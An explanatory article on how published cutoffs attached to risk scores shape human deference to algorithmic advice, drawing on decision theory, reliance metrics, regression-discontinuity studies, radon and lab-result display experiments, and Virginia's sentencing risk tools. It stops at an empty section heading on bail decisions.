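# How risk scores shown against a published cutoff affect human reliance on AI and algorithmic advice

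## What is a risk score with a published cutoff, and what counts as deferring to it?

A risk score is a number that ranks cases by how likely a bad outcome is, or that estimates the likelihood directly. Doctors use risk scores to judge a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke, courts to judge whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again, and banks to judge whether a borrower will default. Some scores come from a short checklist with points for each answer, and others come from a machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs. Many are shown to the decision-maker with a published cutoff, or threshold, which is a score at which the expected action changes. For instance, a clinic might offer a drug to patients whose risk is 5% or higher, and a court might expect release below a certain score and closer supervision above it.

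The person who sees the score usually makes the final decision. The cutoff can make that decision better or worse, depending on several things that people don't distinguish when they talk casually about "the algorithm".

### Prediction, cutoff and recommendation

To turn a prediction of what will probably happen into a recommendation about what to do, someone has to choose a cutoff. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes recommendations as the result of a "normative mapping" from predictions to actions, and points out that many different recommendations fit the same predictions.

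A risk tool might estimate that five defendants have a 4%, 12%, 22%, 35% and 60% chance of missing court or being arrested again. A county that recommends detention at 10% or above would recommend detaining four of them. With a cutoff of 25% it would recommend detaining two, and with a cutoff of 50% only one. Three counties could use the same software and agree on every defendant's risk, but publish these three different cutoffs because they disagree about how much risk justifies detention.

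The same thing happens in medicine on a national scale. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, summarise the 2026 US cholesterol guideline, which attaches two cutoffs to one score. The score, calculated with a set of equations named PREVENT, estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. The guideline recommends cholesterol-lowering drugs at 5% or above, and calls them "reasonable" from 3% to just under 5% if doctor and patient have discussed it. Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, used national survey data to count the adults who take a statin, the usual cholesterol-lowering drug, or qualify for one. PREVENT tends to give lower estimates than the equations it replaced, so switching to it while keeping the old cutoff of 7.5% reduced the count by about 10.4 million.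 Lowering the cutoff to 5% added back about 7.4 million without changing anyone's estimated risk.

US courts often convert scores into a risk level, a label such as "low" or "high" that covers a range of scores, and base the recommendation on that level. APPR's *Promoting Success*, a guide for jurisdictions that use a pretrial tool called the Public Safety Assessment, says that the tool provides a score and makes no recommendation about release or detention. A local group draws up a separate grid that matches scores to presumptive levels of release, and judges make the final decision. In New Orleans, for example, pretrial staff compute one score for failure to appear and another for new criminal activity. The city's grid converts the pair into one of five risk levels and raises the level by one if the defendant has a flag for violent activity. Each level has its own recommendation about release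 and supervision.

### From no score to automatic rule

Albright orders the possible arrangements by how much they rely on the algorithm, from no algorithmic information at one end to a rule that dictates the outcome at the other. With one more distinction, between advice and a default, there are five:

- No score. The person decides from the case alone.
- Score only. The person sees the prediction and works out what to do with it.
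- Score with recommendation. The person also sees which action the cutoff implies, but nothing happens until they decide.
- Default with override. The action follows from the score unless the person actively stops it.
- Automatic rule. The score settles the matter and nobody reviews it.

A score can in practice determine a decision that formally belongs to someone else. Verfassungsblog (2023) describes a case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether a credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, counted as an automated decision. Formally, this was a score-only arrangement, since SCHUFA supplied a number and the bank decided on the loan. But the court that referred the case had said that a score that was too low led to refusal "in almost all cases", and the Court of Justice treated the score itself as the decision.

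"Deployment threshold" can mean an operating threshold or a release threshold. An operating threshold is the cutoff at which a running AI system flags an individual case, such as a patient or a transaction. A release threshold is a published level of capability or risk that governs whether and how a developer deploys an AI model.

### The personal threshold

The standard way to choose a cutoff is to compare the losses from the two possible mistakes. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe this method for a choice between a safe action and a risky one. For a bail judge, jailing the defendant is the safe action and releasing them is the risky one. The loss is $c_I$ if the judge jails someone who would have appeared in court and committed no offence, and $c_{II}$ if the judge releases someone who then commits an offence or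 fails to appear.

Let $p$ be the probability of the bad outcome. The safe action is a mistake only if the outcome would have been good, which has probability $1-p$, so its expected loss is $(1-p)\,c_I$. The risky action is a mistake only if the outcome is bad, so its expected loss is $p\,c_{II}$. The safe action is therefore better when

$$p\,c_{II} > (1-p)\,c_I, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}.$$

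The fraction on the right is the decision-maker's personal threshold, the probability at which the two expected losses are equal. Suppose a judge thinks a wrongful release is three times as bad as a wrongful detention, so $c_I = 1$ and $c_{II} = 3$. The personal threshold is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. At a risk of 20%, the expected loss is 0.6 for release and 0.8 for detention, so the judge should release. At 30%, the expected losses are 0.9 and 0.7, so the judge should detain.

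The threshold depends only on how bad a judge thinks one mistake is relative to the other. A judge who thinks they are equally bad has a threshold of 50%, and one who thinks a wrongful release is nine times as bad as a wrongful detention has a threshold of 10%. These are among the cutoffs of the three imaginary counties, and each county's cutoff can be read as an opinion about how the two mistakes compare.

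The formula can also be used to work out how a cutoff weighs the two errors. Anyone who publishes a cutoff $t$ acts as if a missed case were $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. A cutoff of 7.5% implies a ratio of about 12 to 1, and a cutoff of 5% implies 19 to 1. These ratios are rough for statins, because the formula assumes that treating someone who would have had a heart attack leaves no harm, while statins only lower the risk. Still, a small change in a low cutoff can reflect a large change in how the people who set it weigh the two errors.

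A conscientious person can therefore disagree with a published cutoff for two reasons. They may weigh false alarms against missed cases differently from the people who set the cutoff, or they may know something about the case that the score leaves out. McLaughlin and Spiess give the example of a judge who learns from a defendant's answers in the courtroom, while the algorithm draws on patterns in a database too large for any judge to remember.

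### Deference and appropriate reliance

Deference means doing what the cutoff implies when one's own assessment would have led to a different decision. An override is a human decision that departs from the recommendation or the default.

Deference in this sense can be sensible. In an example from McLaughlin and Spiess, the judge and the algorithm each see a different number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the bad outcome occurs whenever the two numbers add up to at least 1. A judge who sees 0.2 puts the risk at 20% and, with a personal threshold of 25% for detaining, would release. Suppose the judge also sees a warning whenever the algorithm's number is above 0.75. The bad outcome still requires that number to be at least 0.8, but the warning raises the probability of this from 20% to 80%. The judge should now detain, because the warning gave new information about the risk. A judge who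 still puts the risk at 20% after considering the warning, but detains for fear of blame, has also deferred. In that case, the cutoff has influenced the decision beyond the information it provided.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of this tendency and to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. The usual goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and departing from it when it is worse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) splits this into correct reliance on the AI and correct reliance on oneself, and a person can be good at one and poor at the other.

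### Why agreement is weak evidence

To tell whether a person defers to a recommendation, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. A judge who follows the recommendation in 90% of cases might have made the same decision in most of them anyway, so that figure alone is a poor measure of the recommendation's influence.

Laboratory studies usually measure deference by asking for a decision, showing the advice, and asking again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used such a multi-step procedure. Eight reported the agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions that match the advice, and eight reported the switch fraction, which is the share in which people change their first decision after seeing the advice. Neither measure reflects whether the advice was good.

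An invented example shows the difference. Judges A and B each decide the same 100 cases, and the advice is right in 80. Each judge's first decision matches the advice in 80 cases, with both right in 68 and both wrong in 12. In the 20 cases where they disagree, the advice is right in 12 and the judge in 8. Each judge keeps the first decision wherever it matches the advice and switches to the advice in 10 of the 20 disagreements, so each ends up agreeing with the advice in 90% of cases.

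| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Usual name | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | correct AI reliance | 10 | 4 |
| wrong | right | wrong | incorrect self-reliance | 2 | 8 |
| right | wrong | wrong | incorrect AI reliance | 0 | 6 |
| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance | 8 | 2 |

Judge A finishes with 86 correct decisions and Judge B with 74. Each would have had 76 alone, so the same advice improved Judge A's decisions and worsened Judge B's, even though they followed it equally often.

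The table leaves out the 12 cases in which the judge and the advice were both wrong. An older convention, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts every final decision that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. Under that convention, Judge A would have over-relied 12 times, despite never giving up a correct view for a wrong recommendation.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three criteria for excessive reliance, which also conflict. On one, reliance is excessive if people accept advice more often than the advice is right. Both judges meet this criterion, because they accept 90% of the advice and only 80% of it is right. On another, reliance is excessive if people accept wrong advice more often than right advice. Neither judge does, though Judge B is right at the threshold, accepting both kinds 90% of the time. On the most demanding criterion, reliance is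 excessive if people abandon a correct view for wrong advice more often than they abandon a wrong view for right advice. Only Judge B does, with rates of 75% and 33%, compared with Judge A's 0% and 83%. So a report of "over-reliance" means little unless the reader knows which criterion the study used.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. That probability is 50% for both judges. The benchmark is a rational decision-maker who has the same information and chooses whichever side has the better expected payoff. If the case details always revealed which side was right, this ideal judge would follow the advice in 12 of the 20 disagreements (60%) and get 88 cases right. By this standard, both judges rely on the advice slightly too little.

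Guo and colleagues then split the shortfall in two. Someone who follows the advice in exactly half the disagreements, but picks the right half, gets 86 cases right. That person's shortfall of two cases is reliance loss, which comes from following advice too often or too rarely. Any further shortfall is discrimination loss, which comes from following advice in the wrong cases. Judge A has no discrimination loss and Judge B loses 12 cases to it, so telling Judge B to trust the algorithm either more or less would not address the main problem.

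Judge B's pattern can appear in real data. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which online participants answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal rate, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions.

Using expected payoffs also helps with risk scores because the outcome of a single case is a poor guide to whether the decision was right. Releasing a defendant with a 10% risk of rearrest may be the right decision even if that defendant is arrested again.

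### Comparing cases on the two sides of a cutoff

Court and hospital records rarely show what a judge or doctor would have decided without the score. When there is a cutoff, researchers can work around this with a method called regression discontinuity. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019) lists the method's three ingredients: a score, a cutoff, and a treatment that only cases on one side of the cutoff receive. Here the treatment is the label or recommendation, and the outcome is the human's decision.

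In a hypothetical example, a risk score runs from 0 to 100, and defendants who score 60 or more are labelled "high risk". Judges detain 28% of defendants who score 57, 29% of those who score 58, and 30% of those who score 59. If that trend continued, they would detain 31% at 60, but they actually detain 42% at 60 and 43% at 61. Because defendants who score 59 and 60 are nearly alike, the extra 11 percentage points at 60 are the estimated effect of crossing the cutoff. This estimate is valid only if defendants just above and just below the cutoff are otherwise comparable, and if nobody can manipulate scores precisely enough to choose which side a defendant falls on.

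Comparing all cases above a cutoff with all cases below it can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Cattaneo and colleagues revisit data on Turkish towns, where the score is an Islamic party's margin in the 1994 mayoral elections and the cutoff is zero. Overall, fewer young women finished high school in towns that elected an Islamic mayor. Near the cutoff, more finished in towns the party barely won than in towns it barely lost.

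Health researchers apply the same logic to clinical risk scores, but clinics move their cutoffs, a complication that also affects AI systems. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, simulated a prevention programme with room for 30% of patients. Its cutoff began at a risk of 10% and settled near 18%, so a patient at 15% would have received a referral early on but not later. An analysis has to account for which cutoff and which version of the model applied to each patient.

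Regression discontinuity has two limits. It estimates the effect only for cases whose scores lie close to the cutoff. The 11-point jump doesn't measure the effect on defendants who score 20 or 95, and Cattaneo and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the effect is zero at the cutoff and positive or negative elsewhere. The method also misses any effect that having a cutoff has on people on both sides of it. Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026), in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, show that this effect can be large, using data from Malawi, where a randomly chosen group of pupils could win a cash award by scoring in the top 15% of an exam. At the cutoff, the award appeared to raise later test scores. But their estimate of how pupils responded to the threshold itself was negative and more than twice as large as the effect at the cutoff, perhaps because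 such a demanding target discouraged them. A published cutoff could likewise make a judge stricter with every defendant, and comparing defendants who score 59 and 60 would not detect that.

The other limit is that the jump measures the combined effect of everything that changes at the cutoff. If defendants at 60 points receive both the label "high risk" and a recommendation to detain, the 11-point jump is the effect of both together. Eggers, Freier and colleagues (2013) call this a compound treatment in *Regression Discontinuity Designs Based on Population Thresholds*. They found 759 instances in German states of a municipal rule changing at a population threshold, and in only 94 of them did no other rule change at the same threshold.

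Their remedy is to find a period in which only one of the two things changed at the cutoff. Suppose that records from before the court introduced recommendations show a jump of 4 points at the same cutoff. The label alone must account for those 4, which leaves 7 for the recommendation. Albright applies this subtraction, called a difference-in-discontinuities design, to bail records from Kentucky. The design works only if the label's effect at the cutoff was the same in both periods.

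## What does a cutoff add to a bare number?

A home test for radon, a radioactive gas that rises from the ground and can cause lung cancer, might come back as 8 picocuries per litre. Most people can't tell from that number whether to ignore it or call a contractor. If the report adds that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends action at 4 picocuries, they learn that their reading is twice that level. Since the 1980s, researchers have compared how people respond to such numbers with and without a reference level, mostly for medical tests and household hazards.

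### Numbers that are hard to evaluate

The usual explanation for why a reference level helps, from *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), is that some numbers are hard to judge without something to compare them with. Hsee asked 202 students what they would pay for a CD changer. One model held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. Lower distortion means better sound. Students who saw both models offered more for the one with better sound. Among students who saw only one model, those shown the 20-disc model offered more, because they could judge its capacity but couldn't tell whether its distortion rating was good or bad.

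Hsee then told other students that ratings on the market ran from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst). The average score for how well students could judge the rating rose from 1.98 to 2.53 on a four-point scale. Students who saw a single model now offered more for better sound, as did those who saw both. The rating was still harder to judge than disc capacity, which averaged about 3.2.

*Interattribute evaluation theory* (2019) proposes that people first look for a reference value of the same kind, such as an average, and if they find none, may turn to the item's other features. By that logic, a judge who can't tell whether a risk score of 62 is high would rely more on whatever is easier to judge, such as the seriousness of the charge.

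A range or an average describes where scores usually lie, while a cutoff marks the score at which someone thinks people should act. Either can help people interpret a score. An experiment that compares a cutoff with no reference point therefore can't show whether people respond to the cutoff's implied recommendation to act or would have responded just as much to any other reference point.

### Radon and the 4 picocurie action level

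The largest radon experiment of this kind has that problem. In June 1993, researchers funded by the EPA mailed pamphlets to homeowners in two towns in North and South Carolina, and 1,402 people returned the questionnaire. Each pamphlet contained an invented news story and an invented test result for the reader's home. In the radon story, the reading was 8 picocuries, with a lifetime lung cancer risk of 40 in 1,000. In the second story, sand in the foundations contained natural uranium, and the reading was 0.002 picocuries, with a risk of 1 in 100,000. The third story had the same reading as the second, but the radiation came from nuclear waste, and readers had reason to distrust the state official in charge.

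Some homeowners received only the reading and the cancer risk. Others also received a chart with a risk ladder, a scale that shows the risk at several exposure levels. A red arrow marked "your level", and the chart showed the EPA's action level of 4 picocuries. Answers to four questions about danger, the chance of cancer, concern and fear added up to a threat score between 4 and 23.

| Story | Lifetime risk | Mean threat, risk figure only | Mean threat, risk figure and chart |
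|---|---|---|---|
| Radon | 40 in 1,000 | 13.88 | 15.76 |
| Natural uranium | 1 in 100,000 | 9.76 | 7.63 |
| Nuclear waste | 1 in 100,000 | 12.57 | 10.45 |

The chart raised perceived threat when the risk was high and lowered it when the risk was low. It roughly doubled the gap in perceived threat between the radon and natural uranium stories, from 4.1 points to 8.1. With the risk figure alone, readers of the nuclear waste story felt almost as threatened as readers of the radon story, even though the radon risk was 4,000 times as high. The chart widened that gap from 1.3 points to 5.3.

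Another group of radon readers saw a reading ten times higher, without a chart, and their mean threat score was 16.16. Adding the chart therefore had nearly the same effect as multiplying the risk by ten. The chart also reduced intentions to act in both low-risk stories, by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 4 to 20. In the radon story, it raised intentions by about 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

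The action level can't be credited with all of this, because the chart also gave the cancer risk at 11 radon levels, compared radon with stroke, diabetes and colorectal cancer, and marked multiples of the normal outdoor level. Another group received no risk figure, chart or action level, and learned only that their reading was 20 times the outdoor average, or 200 times below it. Their mean threat scores were 16.45 for radon and 10.94 for nuclear waste, so the single comparison worked about as well as the whole chart. However, a multiple of the normal level doesn't measure risk, because the normal level of some hazards is already dangerous, while many times the normal level of others is harmless.

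The same researchers had tested some of the components in earlier experiments with invented radon and asbestos readings. People responded better to the size of the risk when they were given a recommended action standard or explicit advice about what to do at different levels. The risk ladder also helped, but moving a reading from a quarter of the way up the ladder to three-quarters had about the same effect on perceived threat as doubling the actual risk. A designer can therefore make a reading look more or less alarming by choosing where the scale ends, without changing the reading or the cutoff.

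Researchers at the Research Triangle Institute designed a more direct test of the action level in *The effect of bright lines in environmental risk communication*, where a "bright line" is a specific level at which people should act. Two versions of a computer-assisted interview gave the same radon levels, cancer estimates and comparisons with other risks, but only one included the EPA's recommendation for levels above 4 picocuries. The researchers measured changes in perceived risk, plans to test, and the advice people would give a neighbour whose reading was above or below the line. This design could isolate what the cutoff adds, but the abstract doesn't report the results.

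Evidence from people with real readings comes from New York, where a state agency placed radon monitors in about 2,300 homes. *Conventional Wisdom on Risk Communication and Evidence from a Field Experiment* (Johnson and Fisher, 1989) compared booklets that explained the first results. "Command" booklets explicitly told homeowners what to do in given circumstances, while "cajole" booklets encouraged them to weigh the matter themselves. Both types came in versions with and without numerical risks.

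No booklet did best on every measure. Readers of the command booklets were more likely to place their reading correctly on a colour-coded risk chart and less interested in paying for more information. The booklets with numbers did the most to bring perceived risk into line with estimated risk. Readers of the cajole booklet without numbers improved the most on a quiz about radon.

For the colour-coded chart, Johnson and Fisher counted a placement as right if it matched the average risk for people with that exposure. But the cajole booklet with numbers showed readers how to adjust the average for their own household, so some "wrong" placements may have been more accurate than the "right" ones. This matters for cutoffs in general, because judging accuracy against a standard answer makes people who follow instructions look better than people who correctly allow for their own circumstances. The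 experiment also couldn't show which booklet led to better repairs, because homeowners had been advised to wait for a full year's readings before acting.

### Laboratory results with a second reference point

Patients who look up blood tests online usually see one reference point, the standard range, which shows whether a result is normal but not how worried to be if it isn't. Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results*, tried adding a second reference point. They asked 1,618 US adults to imagine viewing their own results for ALT (a liver test), creatinine (a kidney test) and platelets (blood cells that help with clotting). Every participant saw a slightly abnormal result for each test and then a more extreme one.

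All the displays placed the result on a horizontal line. The simplest version marked only the standard range. The new version added a "harm anchor", a mark further out labeled "many doctors are not concerned until here". The researchers averaged two ratings, of how alarming and how urgent each result felt, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Result | Harm anchor | Urgency, range only | Urgency, with anchor | Would seek urgent care, range only | Would seek urgent care, with anchor |
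|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT 80 | 160 | 4.00 | 3.08 | 55.8% | 34.7% |
| Creatinine 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.09 | 3.52 | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Platelets 135 | 100 | 3.72 | 3.66 | 50.0% | 44.2% |
| ALT 360 | 160 | 5.44 | 5.32 | – | – |
| Creatinine 3.4 | 3.0 | 4.81 | 4.71 | – | – |
| Platelets 25 | 100 | 5.26 | 5.09 | – | – |

For ALT and creatinine, the anchor made the slightly abnormal result feel much less urgent and cut by about 21 percentage points the share of people who would contact a doctor urgently or go to hospital. It had no significant effect on the urgency of the extreme results. People therefore distinguished more sharply between mild and serious results, with the gap in urgency between the two ALT values growing from 1.44 to 2.24 points. A 2025 *Correction* by Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues fixed the labels of the three extreme-result rows in the original table but changed no figures.

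The anchor had almost no effect for platelets. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues suggest that this is because of how the scale is laid out. ALT has a narrow normal range within a wide span of possible values, so a result can be well outside the range and still far from dangerous. For platelets, a fall of 50 to 100 below the normal range, only 20% to 40% of the range's width, already changes the risk considerably. A second reference point may add little when results just outside the normal range are already worrying.

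Another version of the display divided the line into coloured blocks with labels such as "borderline high". With this version, people rated the urgency of the mild ALT result at 3.96, nearly the same as with the standard range alone, so named categories were not enough to calm them. The harm anchor also told people what many doctors think, and that reassurance may account for much of its effect. The experiment didn't test an unlabelled mark at the same place, so it can't separate the effect of the cutoff's position from that of the medical opinion attached to it.

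The experiment also can't show that people were right to be calmer. The researchers chose the harm anchors with advice from clinicians, as plausible estimates of when most patients need more urgent attention. They point out that doctors may reasonably disagree about the level and that it should depend on the patient. For example, a mildly raised result can mean something different at a first diagnosis than during long-term treatment. Setting a harm anchor thus involves the same kind of choice as setting a county's cutoff for detention, and a badly placed anchor could reassure people who ought to call their doctor.

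### How one cutoff can hide differences

A cutoff can make a number usable, but it can also lead people to ignore most of the information in it. *Some Criteria for Evaluating Risk Messages* (Weinstein and Sandman, 1993) gives two standards that help separate these effects. Dose-response consistency means that people who face a higher dose of a hazard see more risk or are more ready to act. Uniformity means that people who face the same risk respond in similar ways. A cutoff with clear instructions can improve uniformity, because everyone with a reading of 8 picocuries learns that they should act. But if people attend only to whether they are above or below the cutoff, their response will no longer rise with the dose on either side of it.

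The risk figures in the 1993 pamphlets imply about 5 extra lung cancers per 1,000 people for each picocurie of lifetime exposure. At that rate, the risk is 19.5 in 1,000 for a home at 3.9 picocuries, 20.5 for a home at 4.1, and 2 for a home at the outdoor average of 0.4. Someone who sees only whether a home is above or below the action level would treat the homes at 3.9 and 4.1 differently, although their risks are almost the same, and would treat the homes at 3.9 and 0.4 alike, although one risk is nearly ten times the other. Advice about radon depends largely on how far a household can feasibly reduce it, so the action level was never meant to divide safe homes from dangerous ones.

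Research on laboratory test results shows the flattening more directly. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues had found in earlier work that many people treat all results outside the standard range as equally urgent. The edge of the range acted as a single cutoff, and the harm anchor helped by adding a second one.

In *Using information provision and interactive risk maps to motivate testing for radon*, Timmons and Lunn (2022) tested a similar remedy in an experiment that asked 1,700 adults in Ireland to look up the radon risk where they lived. About 5% of homes in lower-risk areas have high radon levels, compared with 10% in moderate-risk areas and at least 20% in high-risk areas. Some maps showed all three categories. Others showed only "high" and "lower", which gave moderate-risk areas the same label as areas with half their risk.

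Adding the moderate category made people in moderate-risk areas think their home was more likely to have high radon. It did not reduce perceived risk in high-risk areas, although an extra category could have made "high" stand out less. People who saw three categories were somewhat more willing to test their homes, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for age, education and other characteristics.

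Timmons and Lunn also varied whether the map gave a number, such as "1 in 5 homes", or only a label, such as "high risk". The numbers raised both perceived likelihood and willingness to test, so people were using information that the label left out. Perceived likelihood rose even in lower-risk areas, which suited an environmental agency that wanted more people to test but isn't evidence that people's estimates became more accurate.

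*Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (Lustria, Atrinawati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies and found that visual and written cues could make results clearer, but could also exaggerate small deviations or fail to signal serious ones. Patients often struggled with borderline values in particular.

We can learn little about such marginal cases from the experiments on radon charts and harm anchors. The 1993 pamphlets used readings of 8 and 0.002 picocuries, both far from the action level of 4. The ALT results of 80 and 360 were also far from the anchor of 160. These experiments show that a reference point helps people tell a clearly high value from a clearly low one, but they don't measure how much more strongly people react to a radon reading of 4.1 than to one of 3.9.

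### From lay people to professionals

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who imagined a result and said what they would do. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results*, van der Mee, Schaper and colleagues (2024) reviewed 18 studies of how to present laboratory results. Sixteen used invented results, four recruited real patients, and only one measured what people did afterwards.

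Real behaviour can be harder to shift than stated intentions. Lustria and colleagues describe a US medical centre where patients messaged their clinician within a day of viewing 17.4% of outpatient results. Adding patient-friendly explanations did not meaningfully reduce the messages. Those explanations were not harm anchors, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about the 21-point drop in people who said they would seek urgent care.

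*Dissemination of Drinking Water Contamination Data to Consumers*, a systematic review, includes a study in which researchers labelled wells as safe or unsafe according to their arsenic content. Arsenic in urine later fell significantly among people who had been using unsafe wells. The comparison did not adjust for initial differences between the groups, and it can't show whether a number without a label would have worked as well.

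A cutoff could matter less or more to professionals than to these participants. Hsee suggests that people's ability to evaluate a number depends on how much they know about the spread of possible values. A judge who has seen a thousand scores from the same tool may know that 62 is high without any label, so the judge should learn less from the cutoff. A doctor who receives a score from a newly installed AI system is closer to the homeowner with a first radon reading, because the doctor can't judge from medical experience whether 0.31 is high for that model.

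The experiments also lacked much of what would let researchers observe deference. Participants had little information beyond the number and its explanation. They had not examined a patient or questioned a defendant, so they had no independent assessment to give up when a cutoff suggested a different conclusion. They were judging a risk to themselves, once, and would not have to justify the decision later. Their answers can show whether a reference point makes a number easier to interpret, but not whether a professional would abandon a well-founded opinion because a score passed a cutoff.

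People may also compare a number with a cutoff they already know. *Implementing a Community-Led Arsenic Mitigation Intervention for Private Well Users* describes interviews from a water safety programme in American Indian communities. Some participants remembered the old federal limit for arsenic in drinking water, 50 micrograms per litre, and often thought the current limit of 10, set in 2001, was unnecessary or too cautious. Clinicians who have used one treatment threshold for years might judge a new one the same way.

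## Do judges decide differently on the two sides of a cutoff?

Judges treat similar defendants differently depending on which side of a cutoff their scores fall. In Virginia, people who scored just below a cutoff were less likely to go to jail than those just above it. In a large mid-Atlantic city, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention. But judges in both places often overrode the recommendation, and it is much harder to find out whether they did so in the right cases.

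### Virginia's cutoff for avoiding jail

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the state set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the resulting tool, a points checklist to predict who would be convicted of another felony within three years. The state's sentencing commission built it from a study of 1,500 nonviolent offenders. The points depend on the offence, age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the 9 added for five or more previous spells in jail or prison.

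The commission set the cutoff so that the lowest-scoring 25% would fall below it. The cutoff therefore came from a target for prison beds, not from weighing an unnecessary jail term against a new crime. Courts began using the tool statewide in July 2002. It covers people convicted of a drug, larceny or fraud offense who have no record of violence and for whom the ordinary sentencing guidelines call for jail or prison.

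Judges see little more than which side of the cutoff the defendant is on. The official who fills in the form ticks a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet if the score is below the cutoff. Judges can look up the score on a later page, but it only ranks defendants and gives no probability of reoffending. A tick is a recommendation for probation or another alternative, or for a shorter jail term if the defendant was facing prison. Judges are free to ignore the recommendation.

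In the 2019 draft, defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Age, race, sex, criminal record and the guideline sentence didn't jump at the cutoff, so officials probably weren't adjusting scores to get particular people under it. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also concludes that judges changed their sentencing in response to the tool. In its online appendix (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023), the estimated difference in sentence length is 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 3.3 months.

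More than one thing changed at the cutoff, as with the bail recommendations that Albright studied in Kentucky. Virginia judges must explain in writing any sentence that departs from the guidelines, and diversion counts as following the guidelines when the box recommending it is ticked. A judge needed a written reason to divert someone just above the cutoff, but not someone just below it. The jump in diversion at the cutoff measures the combined effect of the recommendation and the saved paperwork.

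Judges diverted 44% of the defendants with a ticked box, which recommended diversion, and 16% of those without one. The 28-point gap overstates the box's influence, because people far below the cutoff tend to have shorter criminal records than people far above it, and judges would have diverted more of them anyway. Judges also kept a lot of discretion and declined to follow most of the recommendations for diversion.

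### What happened to people without the recommendation

The tool was meant to reduce incarceration but did not. To measure its overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared how sentences changed after July 2002 for offenders the tool covered and for those it did not. The chance of incarceration rose by 1 percentage point and sentences lengthened by about 4%, but neither change was statistically significant. Reconvictions within three years did not fall either.

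Stevenson and Doleac infer that judges responded to an empty box as well as a ticked one, because if judges diverted more people below the cutoff and the total stayed the same, they must have diverted fewer above it. The 2019 draft supports this with estimated scores for people sentenced before the tool existed. After the tool was introduced, sentences fell by about 7% for the lowest-risk fifth of defendants and rose by about 10% for the highest-risk fifth. The comparison at the cutoff could not show this because it measures only the gap between the two sides.

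Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only increase the recommended sentence, by raising the top of the guideline range for people who scored above certain cutoffs. People just above the first cutoff received sentences about 34% longer than people just below it. But after Virginia introduced the tool, average sentences for rape fell by about 24%, and the chance of incarceration fell by 5 percentage points. Several judges told the researchers that they felt more comfortable giving a lenient sentence when they could point to a low score.

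Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, in *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, found a similar split in more than 10,000 court records from before and after Broward County, Florida, adopted a risk tool called COMPAS. Judges confined people with low scores less often than they had confined comparable people before the tool, and people with high scores more often. Overall confinement fell for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened. The total effect of a cutoff therefore depends on how many people fall on each side and how strongly judges react to each result.

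A later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions looks more favourable to the tool. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, a recommendation for diversion raised the chance of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. These figures describe people who received the recommendation, so total incarceration could have stayed the same if other defendants fared worse.

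Judges could have reduced incarceration by following the tool more closely. In simulations by Stevenson and Doleac, incarceration would have fallen by 19 points if every defendant below the cutoff had avoided jail, and by 7 points if those facing prison had served 12 months in jail instead. In practice, the share of eligible offenders who received diversion fell from 34% to 33%, according to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018).

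The 2019 draft also found signs that judges used the scores less over time. It cites a survey in which only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the tool's results, while 38% relied mainly on their own experience.

The tool's low accuracy gives some support to the sceptics. In a randomly chosen pair of one person who reoffended and one who didn't, the person who reoffended has the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with more data, but its accuracy was only 59%. Accuracy is low partly because the tool covers a fairly uniform group of people, who are hard to rank. Because the score contains so little information, closer compliance might have done little to reduce crime, so judges' overrides can't be the only reason for the disappointing results.

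### Bail decisions in a mid-Atlantic city

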